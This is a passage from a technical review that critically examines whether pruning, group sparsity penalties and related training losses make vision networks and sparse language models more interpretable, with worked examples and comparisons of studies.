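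Crowd workers gave 37,500 answers in three tests. In a pre-study, they compared heatmaps from the original network and a pruned one, and chose the more "reasonable" heatmap. Excluding ties, 53.4% of the answers favoured the pruned network at a pruning rate of 2, but 47.1% did at a rate of 32.

In the next test, raters compared networks with rates of 1 (unpruned), 2, 4 and 8 in pairs, on a scale from −2 to 2, and the preference for mild pruning nearly vanished. The network with a rate of 2 beat the original by an average of 0.013 points, and the largest of the six average differences was 0.027. Each average comes from 2,500 answers, which varied enough that chance alone would typically move it by about 0.02. The raters also barely agreed with one another, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

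In the last test, people saw only the 10% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest and had to name the object.

| Compression rate | Average preference over the other networks | Objects named correctly | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unpruned) | −0.017 | 85.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 0.007 | 86.4% | 9.0% |
| 4 | −0.006 | 82.1% | 12.6% |
| 8 | 0.015 | 81.2% | 13.4% |
| 32 | not tested | 81.3% | 14.2% |

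Merkle and colleagues conclude that mild pruning works best, improving both explainability and the network's accuracy. But the gain in naming objects at a rate of 2 is 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. The drop of about four points at higher rates is more reliable. People liked the network pruned at a rate of 8 best, even though its maps helped them least.

Even the drop doesn't necessarily mean the explanations got worse, because the test measures whether the pixels a network relies on are the ones people need. For one photograph of a person with a chainsaw, the network with a rate of 4 relied mainly on the saw, and all five raters recognised it. The network with a rate of 8 relied more on the person's pose and a tree, and none of the raters recognised it. If the second network really did decide this way, its map explained the decision accurately, even though the decision itself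 was questionable.

### Comparing heatmaps with object outlines

Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues used object outlines instead of human judges in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* They removed single weights from two ResNets and two vision transformers, in rounds, and repeated the full learning-rate schedule after each round. They then scored heatmaps in two ways:

- Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the heatmap's total value that lies inside the object's outline.
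- Relevance rank accuracy starts from the number of pixels the object covers, K. It is the share of the K highest-valued pixels that lie inside the outline.

Suppose an object covers four pixels with heatmap values 5, 3, 1 and 1, and the background pixels are all zero except for two with values 4 and 2. The mass accuracy is 10/16, or about 0.63. The four highest values are 5, 4, 3 and 2, and two of them belong to the object, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

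Cassano and colleagues report sweet spots, where accuracy and heatmap scores both improve, at 15% sparsity for ResNet18 and 25.8% for ResNet50. Of the two transformers, Swin had only a partial sweet spot, at 50%, and ViT-B-32 had none. They picked these levels out of a long series of pruned networks, so some would probably have looked good by chance. The levels also differ from one network to the next, which adds to the doubt.

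At higher sparsity, the ResNets' heatmap scores stayed stable or rose while their accuracy fell. Cassano and colleagues suggest that pruning may make the heatmaps clearer. But a network can still misclassify an object that its heatmap highlights. As they pruned ResNet50, its label for one photograph of a fish changed from "sturgeon" to "chameleon" and then to "Komodo dragon", while the heatmap increasingly emphasised the scaly texture.

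Ghosh and Batmanghelich (2023), in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, saw heatmaps change in the opposite direction. In each round, they removed 10% of the remaining individual weights from a ResNet that identifies 200 bird species and an Inception network that classifies skin lesions. For a rusty blackbird, the original network's heatmap covered the bird's body. With about 23% of the weights left, it also marked the background. The bird network's accuracy had already fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 28% of the weights left, so the heatmap may show what a failing network does rather than what sparsity does to a working one.

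They also trained a simple classifier that reads named concepts from the network's internal representation and uses them to predict the species. For each species, they listed the three concepts with the most weight. For the house sparrow, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill replaced black upperparts and a brown primary colour. For malignant skin lesions, one of the top concepts in the heavily pruned network was a typical pigment network, which is not a clinical sign of malignancy.

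Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that such changes may explain the loss of accuracy. However, their table shows that all ten listed bird species had lost at least one of their top three concepts after the first round, which removed only 10% of the weights. Many of the concepts overlap, such as a grey breast, a grey belly and grey underparts, so a small change in the network could easily reorder them. Retraining without any pruning might also reorder them.

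### The missing control

Earlier comparisons probably lacked a control for retraining because researchers retrain a pruned network to repair it, and the original needs no repair. The three heatmap studies above compare retrained, pruned networks with a dense one that did not get the same additional training. In the experiment by Cassano and colleagues, even the most lightly pruned network had gone through the training schedule twice, so the higher accuracy at their sweet spots could come partly from the second pass.

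Zhang fine-tuned a dense DeiT-III transformer in the same way as the pruned ones. Fine-tuning raised its average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89, although its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. It also improved the heatmaps' scores on the insertion test, which reveals pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the model becomes confident. The pruned models scored worse on this test than the fine-tuned dense model. As with the unit scores, comparing them only with the original model could have suggested the opposite.

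The opposite test, deletion, starts by removing the pixels the heatmap ranks as most important. If the model's confidence falls quickly, the heatmap supposedly found the right pixels. Pruned models' heatmaps appeared better on this test, but the models were also more fragile, losing confidence faster even when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. The heatmap's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the dense model to 0.14 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.01 with 90% removed.

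This matters for *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, the one heatmap study here that removed filters or channels. Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues pruned convolutional networks that label every pixel of a scene and estimate depth or the orientation of surfaces. One of their two structured methods was Network Slimming, which penalises batch-normalisation scales. They scored Grad-CAM heatmaps with a deletion test that removes whole image segments. The scores stayed fairly stable at moderate sparsity and dropped at around 90%, along with performance. A third network, pruned only by removing individual weights, kept its scores better.

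The comparison between structured and unstructured pruning is confounded, because each method was tested on a different combination of network, tasks and data. Demetriou and colleagues also do not describe a random-order baseline, so the scores could have stayed high because the pruned networks became more fragile, even as the heatmaps got worse. At most, their result suggests that removing a moderate share of the channels does not ruin Grad-CAM heatmaps.

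### Small circuits in sparse language models

The most impressive evidence that sparsity can simplify a network's decisions comes from language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

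The researchers describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the channels that run through the whole model. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze every other node at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

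One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies this information to the end of the string. A different circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that long lists would mislead the model. Long lists also misled similarly capable dense models.

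Counting edges favours sparse models because most of their possible connections are already missing. Still, a person can follow a circuit of 12 nodes, and deleting the circuits' nodes severely harmed performance on the tasks. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

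The result does not carry over to a penalty on whole filters, because the two methods change a network in nearly opposite ways. When Gao and colleagues widened a model but kept the number of non-zero weights fixed, it became more capable and easier to interpret because it had more units with fewer connections each. A filter-wise group penalty leaves fewer units, and the remaining filters keep all their connections to the surviving channels. A penalty on single channel slices is closer to their method, because it cuts connections between units and can leave the units in place.

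At a given size, sparser models predicted code less well, and Gao and colleagues have not yet found a way to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

### Class circuits in pruned vision transformers

Zhang looked for the same benefit in vision transformers from which individual weights were removed after training. The weights did become more modular. The measure uses an algorithm that sorts the units of each block into groups and adds up the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group. The modularity gap is this total for randomly shuffled weights minus the total for the real ones. The gap was 0.27 in the dense model, 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and 1.03 with 90% removed.

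Much of the increase reflects where the zeros fall. When the shuffling left the zeros in place, the gap at 70% was only 0.33. Even this gain may not apply to convolutional networks. According to Zhang, Filan and colleagues had earlier found that pruning made simple fully connected networks more modular than their shuffled copies, but not small convolutional ones.

More modular weights did not lead to simpler decisions. For each of 100 ImageNet classes, Zhang searched for a class circuit, a small set of nodes that reproduces the model's yes-or-no decision about the class when all other nodes are fixed at their average activation. Circuit sizes are comparable only at matched fidelity, where each circuit reproduces its own model equally well. Otherwise, a circuit could be smaller just because it reproduces its model less accurately.

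Fidelity here is Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement. Suppose a circuit and its model each label half of 100 images positive and give the same label to 85. They would match on 50 by chance, so κ is (85 − 50)/(100 − 50) = 0.7. For each class, Zhang found the lowest κ among the models' circuits and trimmed the other circuits until their κ fell to that level. For American alligators, the lowest κ was 0.68 and the dense model's circuit had 0.72, so trimming reduced that circuit from 16.7% to 15.8% of the nodes.

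After matching, the dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes on average, or about 11,100. The pruned models' circuits were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes. They contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

Fine-tuning accounts for part of the growth in circuit size and pruning for the rest. Circuits in the fine-tuned dense model were 0.24 points larger than in the original, and those in a model that lost 70% of its weights were another 0.58 points larger. The evidence at 90% pruning is weaker, because the difference disappeared in a smaller test that replaced the removed nodes with activations from other images instead of averages. No test showed a clear reduction in circuit size.

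To test whether circuits of 11,000 nodes capture anything specific, Zhang pruned the model without retraining it, then restored some of the lost weights. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93% of the damage to the classes' probabilities (on a logarithmic scale), compared with at most 42% when the same number of weights were restored elsewhere.

Sparse training simplifies circuits but pruning does not. Zhang suggests this is because training can organise a model's computation around sparsity, whereas pruning cuts weights out of a computation already in place. Group penalties fall somewhere in between, because they act during training, but Wen and colleagues applied theirs to a network that was already trained.

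Zhang did not test structured pruning, but a test of it would equally need matched fidelity and the fine-tuned control. It would also need to compare circuits by their number of filters, not their share of the network's nodes, because removing filters reduces the total number of nodes. Wen and colleagues, for example, compressed AlexNet from 1,376 filters to 998. If a class circuit used 200 filters both before and after, its share would rise from 14.5% to 20% even though the decision had become no more complicated.

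### How much of a network does one filter need?

*Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) studies circuits in convolutional networks, including one trained with a group penalty. They chose a single filter and removed as much of the preceding network as they could while preserving that filter's activations. They removed kernels, their term for one channel slice of one filter, and did no retraining. To rank the kernels, they multiplied each one's contribution to its filter's map by the gradient of the chosen filter's activation.

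The complete circuit for one third-layer AlexNet filter could be drawn with 13 of its 12,864 preceding kernels, which involve at most 12 other filters. A synthetic image that strongly activates the filter looks complicated, but the circuit mostly detects a magenta dot on the right of the image patch.

Few filters are this simple. When Hamblin and colleagues kept only 0.1% of the kernels in the group-penalised AlexNet, 81% of the circuits no longer had any path from the image to the chosen filter. When they kept half of the kernels, the activations of all 896 filters in the last three layers had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals over 2,000 images. A filter can thus depend on a small part of the network, but different filters may need different parts, so the network as a whole may still need many filters.

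For the group-penalised AlexNet, they fine-tuned a trained network for 50 epochs with an ℓ1 penalty and a second term:

Σ over channels (Σ over filters √s)²

where s is the sum of the absolute weights in one kernel. If two filters each read a channel with s = 1, that channel adds (1 + 1)² = 4. If one filter reads it with s = 2, the channel adds only 2. The penalty therefore encourages each channel to feed few filters. Between 54% and 82% of the kernels survived in the second to fifth layers, and all of them in the first. Hamblin and colleagues do not report whether any whole filters disappeared. Accuracy fell from 56.6% to 53.0%.

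Even in this network, ranking kernels by gradient preserved the chosen filters better than ranking them by weight size. The weights that a penalty leaves large are therefore not necessarily the ones a particular feature depends on.

The penalised network still had polysemantic filters. One fifth-layer filter responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines, and another to monkey faces and written text. Hamblin and colleagues extracted one circuit for the terriers and one for the cylinders, and found that the two shared most of their first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. When they split the same images at random into two mixed sets, the two circuits were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the filter combines two separate computations rather than detecting a hidden similarity between terriers and cylinders.

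Separate circuits alone do not prove that a filter is polysemantic. A filter that detects concentric circles also had nearly separate circuits for arcs at different angles, although most people would call a circle a single feature. For the terrier filter, the evidence is in the images. The penalty did not eliminate polysemantic filters, but it may have reduced their number, since Hamblin and colleagues did not count them before and after applying it.

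## Sparse groups that are given a meaning

Hamblin and colleagues found filters in their group-penalised AlexNet that still responded to both terriers and metal cylinders. The penalty did not specify what a filter should detect. Other researchers have given sparse groups a meaning, either by tying each group to something already known or by adding a loss that describes what a unit should respond to. Such groups are often easier to read, but this is usually due more to the assigned meaning than to the sparsity.

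### One group for each input

The simplest way to give a group a meaning is to attach it to an input variable. *Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Neural Networks* (Scardapane, Comminiello and colleagues, 2016) puts all the weights leaving a unit into one group, and counts each input as a unit. If the penalty removes an input's group, the network no longer uses that variable. Statisticians call this feature selection, where a "feature" is an input variable rather than a pattern that a filter detects.

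Wen and colleagues trained a digit network with a penalty that disconnected about 40% of the pixels, mostly at the border, and cut the first hidden layer from 500 units to 294. The network's error fell slightly, from 1.43% to 1.34%. A reader can mark the disconnected pixels on the image but has no similar map for the 206 missing hidden units.

Scardapane and colleagues produced a similar map of MNIST pixels and tested two tasks whose inputs are measurements instead of pixels. They trained fully connected networks with weight decay or the sparse group lasso and averaged the results over 25 runs.

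| Task | Inputs | Inputs kept, weight decay | Inputs kept, sparse group lasso | Hidden units kept, weight decay | Hidden units kept, sparse group lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 676.4 | 581.8 | 655 | 146 |
| Motor faults from electrical signals | 48 | 48.0 | 47.4 | 87 | 50 |
| Forest type from map data | 54 | 54.0 | 52.7 | 115 | 57 |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point in each task. On the digits, even weight decay with a cut-off for small weights dropped 108 pixels. If a pixel is blank in every training image, the data loss does not depend on its weights, so any penalty can shrink them. Part of the pixel map therefore shows only that the images have empty margins.

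In the other two tasks, the penalty removed many hidden units but almost none of the input measurements. Most of those measurements may well be useful. But these are the tasks where a person could have learned something new from which measurements were kept, and they learned very little.

### Selecting the right inputs

A list of selected inputs helps with interpretation only if it is correct. To define correctness, Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, assume that a true network generated the data. An input is significant if changing its value can change that network's output. A method is selection-consistent if, given enough data, it almost certainly assigns non-zero weights to every significant input and exactly zero to all the others.

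They know of no proof that the ordinary group lasso has this property. It penalises all inputs with the same strength, so a penalty strong enough to remove the irrelevant ones may shrink the relevant ones too much. Their remedy, the adaptive group lasso, trains the network twice. The first run uses the ordinary penalty and gives each input k a group of weights with length ‖û_k‖. The second run uses the penalty

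ζ · Σ ‖u_k‖ / ‖û_k‖^γ

where ζ sets the overall strength and γ is 2 in their experiments. If one input's group has length 2 after the first run and another's has length 0.1, the second run multiplies their penalties by 0.25 and 100. The weaker input then faces a penalty 400 times as strong.

The proof follows the same two steps. As the data grow, the first run keeps the weight lengths for significant inputs above a positive bound and shrinks the others towards zero, so the second run's penalty on irrelevant inputs grows without limit. Keeping an irrelevant input can improve the fit by at most a fixed multiple of its weights' length, so with enough data, setting those weights to zero always lowers the loss.

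Dinh and Ho simulated 100 datasets, each with 50 inputs, ten of them significant. The adaptive method found exactly the right ten in 63 runs, while the ordinary group lasso never did. Except in one failed run, the ordinary method kept all ten significant inputs along with irrelevant ones. When they added 13 columns of random noise to the 13 real variables in a dataset of Boston house prices, the ordinary method did not reliably separate the real variables from the noise. They chose the strength of both penalties by prediction error, and the strength that gives the best predictions may be too weak to remove every irrelevant input. The pixels kept in a digit network may likewise include some that the network doesn't need.

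The theorem does not cover those digit networks, because it requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU, and inputs that vary freely, which excludes pixels that are always blank. *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso* (Dinh and Ho, 2020) gives a result for networks with one hidden layer, which the theorem extends to deep networks, including convolutional ones.

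Convolution also limits the use of input groups. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so it has a separate group for each input channel but not for each pixel. A colour photograph has only three channels, which are red, green and blue.

### Why hidden filters have no fixed identity

Dinh and Ho rely on the fact that every network computing the true function must use the same significant inputs. This does not extend to hidden units because, as Dinh and Ho point out, rearranging the units of a hidden layer together with their connections leaves the function unchanged. Filter 17 in one training run may correspond to filter 203 in another, or to no single filter at all, even though input 300 is the same pixel in every run. The trained network may also have more hidden units than the one that generated the data. There is therefore no unique set of correct filters for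 a penalty on hidden filters to recover.

Permuting the units within a layer changes neither the loss nor the most popular penalties. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) conjectures that this symmetry explains why artificial networks are less modular than brains. It proposes placing every unit at a point in space, penalizing longer connections more, and swapping units during training to shorten their connections. The penalty on a unit's connections then depends on its location.

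A filter-wise group penalty has the same symmetry as weight decay. A penalty on blocks of filters breaks this symmetry, because moving filters between blocks can change the total penalty. The total still depends only on the filters' lengths.

### Penalising activations instead of weights

A block can acquire a meaning if the penalty applies to what its units do. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, arranged units on a grid and trained them on small patches of natural images. In simplified form, they minimise the average over patches x of

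Σ_i √( Σ_{j near i} s_j(x)² )

where s_j(x) is the response of unit j. Each grid point i contributes one group, made up of the units around it, so neighbouring groups overlap. The filters must stay orthogonal, because otherwise they could reduce the penalty by shrinking to zero.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009), in *Learning Invariant Features through Topographic Filter Maps*, use a similar penalty but also require the activations z to reconstruct the patch from a set of learned patterns D:

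½‖x − Dz‖² + λ · Σ_i √( Σ_{j near i} z_j² )

(This version leaves out the part that trains a fast predictor of z.) In both cases, neighbouring filters on the grid came to detect edges of similar orientation.

An example with four units shows why. Suppose units A and B respond to vertical edges and units C and D to horizontal ones. Half of the patches produce the activations (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other half (0, 0, 1, 1). All four filters have length 1.

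| Blocks | Average penalty on activations | Penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| A with C, B with D | 2 | 2.83 |

The activation penalty, unlike the weight penalty, is computed from the network's responses to images, so it favours putting units that are active together into the same block. Because the grid's neighbourhoods overlap, it also favours putting such units in adjacent groups, and orientation changes gradually across the map.

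The meaning comes from the statistics of natural images, in which filters for similar orientations tend to respond to the same edges. People can easily recognise this meaning because a picture of a filter shows its orientation. In deeper layers, units that are often active together may detect different things. Boats and water appear together in many photographs, so a penalty of this kind might put their detectors side by side. Such a block would make sense as a scene rather than an object.

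### Telling each filter what to detect

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, train each filter in the last convolutional layers to respond to one part of one kind of object, such as a cat's head. The training images need category labels but not part labels.

Their loss compares each activation map with a set of templates. If the map has n × n positions, there are n² positive templates, each with its peak at a different position. A template's value at distance d from its peak, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, is

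τ · max(1 − 4d/n, −1)

where τ is a small constant. For n = 8, the value is τ at the peak, 0.5τ one step away, 0 at two steps and −τ at four or more. One further template has the value −τ everywhere.

A map's fit to a template is the sum of their position-by-position products. A map with an activation of 2 at the template's peak and zeros elsewhere scores 2τ. Adding another activation of 2 four steps away lowers the score to zero. The extra template, which has only negative values, scores highest when the filter does not activate.

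During training, the method assigns each filter to the category whose images activate it most. The loss pushes the filter's map towards the positive template centred on the map's strongest activation for images of that category, and towards no activation for all other images. The loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates, so it is lowest when each map clearly fits one template.

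Zhang and colleagues tested AlexNet and three VGG networks on 37 animal categories and report that the filters were more meaningful than those of ordinary networks. They left out residual networks because shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019) uses the same kind of loss, again to make each filter represent one object part across different images.

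The loss makes activations sparse across categories and positions but removes no filters. It gives filters a meaning by penalising other kinds of detector. A filter that responds to the eyes of both cats and dogs would be easy to understand, but the loss penalises it for being active in two categories. The loss also penalises a filter that responds to both eyes of one cat, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the left and right eyes may need separate filters.

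### A few filters for each class

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi (2021), in *Elite BackProp*, also use class labels but let classes share filters. For each class, they add up every filter's average activation on that class's images during training. The K filters with the highest totals become the class's "elite". The training loss then includes

Σ over images Σ over filters outside the elite (D_j / D_K) · a_j

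where a_j is the filter's average activation on the image, D_j its running total for the image's class, and D_K the total of the lowest-ranked elite filter. If D_K is 100, a filter with a total of 90 has a coefficient of 0.9, and one with a total of 10 has a coefficient of 0.1. The penalty therefore acts hardest on filters that narrowly miss the elite, which widens the gap between a class's chosen filters and the rest.

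To test whether this makes the network easier to explain, they applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16. They recorded whether each filter was active on each image and trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from those records. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are active and B is not, the image shows a highway". Fidelity is the share of images on which the tree agrees with the network.

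The table compares ordinary training, a penalty that keeps average activations low without using classes, and the class-wise method. The road images show forest roads, highways and streets, and the animal images show six kinds of animal. Each number in the table is an average over three runs.

| Images | Training | Network accuracy | Filters used in the rules | Rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
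| Roads | Ordinary | 87.5% | 44 | 56 | 82.4% |
| Roads | Sparse activations | 88.9% | 19 | 36 | 84.4% |
| Roads | Class-wise sparsity | 89.5% | 12 | 36 | 89.9% |
| Animals | Ordinary | 86.5% | 54 | 63 | 57.7% |
| Animals | Sparse activations | 87.9% | 42 | 41 | 59.3% |
| Animals | Class-wise sparsity | 89.2% | 26 | 32 | 72.7% |

For roads, sparsity without class information reduces the number of filters from 44 to 19, and adding class information reduces it to 12. Class information matters more than sparsity alone for fidelity on roads, and for both fidelity and the number of filters on animals. A winner-take-all method, which keeps only the layer's strongest activations, reached almost the same fidelity on animals (71.2%), but its rules used 48 filters.

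Shorter rules are easier to read, but a rule that mentions filter A explains little until somebody works out what A detects, and the evidence for what filters detect consists of selected pictures. A class's elite could include a polysemantic filter, because the penalty depends on how strongly a filter responds to a class, not on why it responds. The rules for animals also disagree with the network on more than a quarter of the images, so they are only a rough guide to its decisions.

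### Training a network to fall into clusters

Another approach is to separate parts of a network from one another in the hope that each part will have a recognisable function. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) introduced ways to train fully connected networks for this separation, so that engineers might be able to divide them into meaningful clusters.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tested that hope more directly. They divided a layer's input and output units into clusters and defined clusterability as the share of the squared weights that lie within clusters. If the squared weights add up to 30 within clusters and 10 between them, clusterability is 0.75. They trained the network to increase this value. They used four clusters of consecutive units, because choosing the initial clusters more carefully brought no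 lasting benefit.

They then tested the clusters of a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the network with one cluster at a time to see which classes it could recognise alone, and switched off only that cluster to see which classes depended on it. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, which looks like the hoped-for specialisation, but the clusters of an ordinary network divided in the same way also specialised in particular classes. In a language model trained on chemistry questions, neither version specialised by type of question.

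The comparison with an ordinary network matters here. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*, a workshop paper (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), had presented different, disjoint and smaller circuits for CIFAR-10 labels as a promising result. The 2025 paper concludes that the clusters did not bring the expected interpretability benefits.

Clustering did shrink the circuits for individual classes by roughly 38%, as those in the ordinary network contained 61.25% more parameters on average. The penalty acted on only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, and Golechha and colleagues infer that training had restructured the circuits. Cutting a few connections may instead make many earlier weights irrelevant to a class. In either case, a smaller circuit takes less work to inspect, even if the clusters have no clear meaning.

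Zhang, whose pruned vision transformers had more modular weights but not smaller circuits, cites this work as evidence that separate weights need not perform separate functions. Zhang also cites Béna and Goodman (2025), who found that built-in modules in toy networks specialised only when they were almost completely separate. The loss used by Golechha and colleagues encourages only separation. Like a block norm, it has no term that would assign trucks to one cluster and ships to another.

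### Keeping the filters that explain the output

Some researchers use explanation methods to decide which filters to keep. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom and colleagues (2021) use layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the network's output score backwards through the layers, and remove the filters that receive the least relevance. *C-SWAP* (2025) instead selects parts of a network by their estimated causal effect on its predictions. Both criteria are more clearly linked to the network's decisions than a filter's norm is, and the second resembles the accuracy-based index of Abbasi-Asl and Yu.

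But relevance measures how much a filter contributes to an output, not what the filter detects. Ranking filters by relevance can even favour polysemantic ones. Suppose half of the images show dogs and half show street scenes. A filter that detects only dog noses has a relevance of 0.4 on the dog images and 0 on the street scenes, so its average is 0.2. A filter that responds to both dog noses and metal poles has a relevance of 0.3 on each half, so its average is 0.3. A method that deletes the filter with the lower average will delete the dog-nose filter, even though it is easier to understand.

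Calculating relevance separately for each class would show that the mixed filter contributes to both dogs and street scenes. But someone would still have to work out why, as with Abbasi-Asl and Yu's per-class index.
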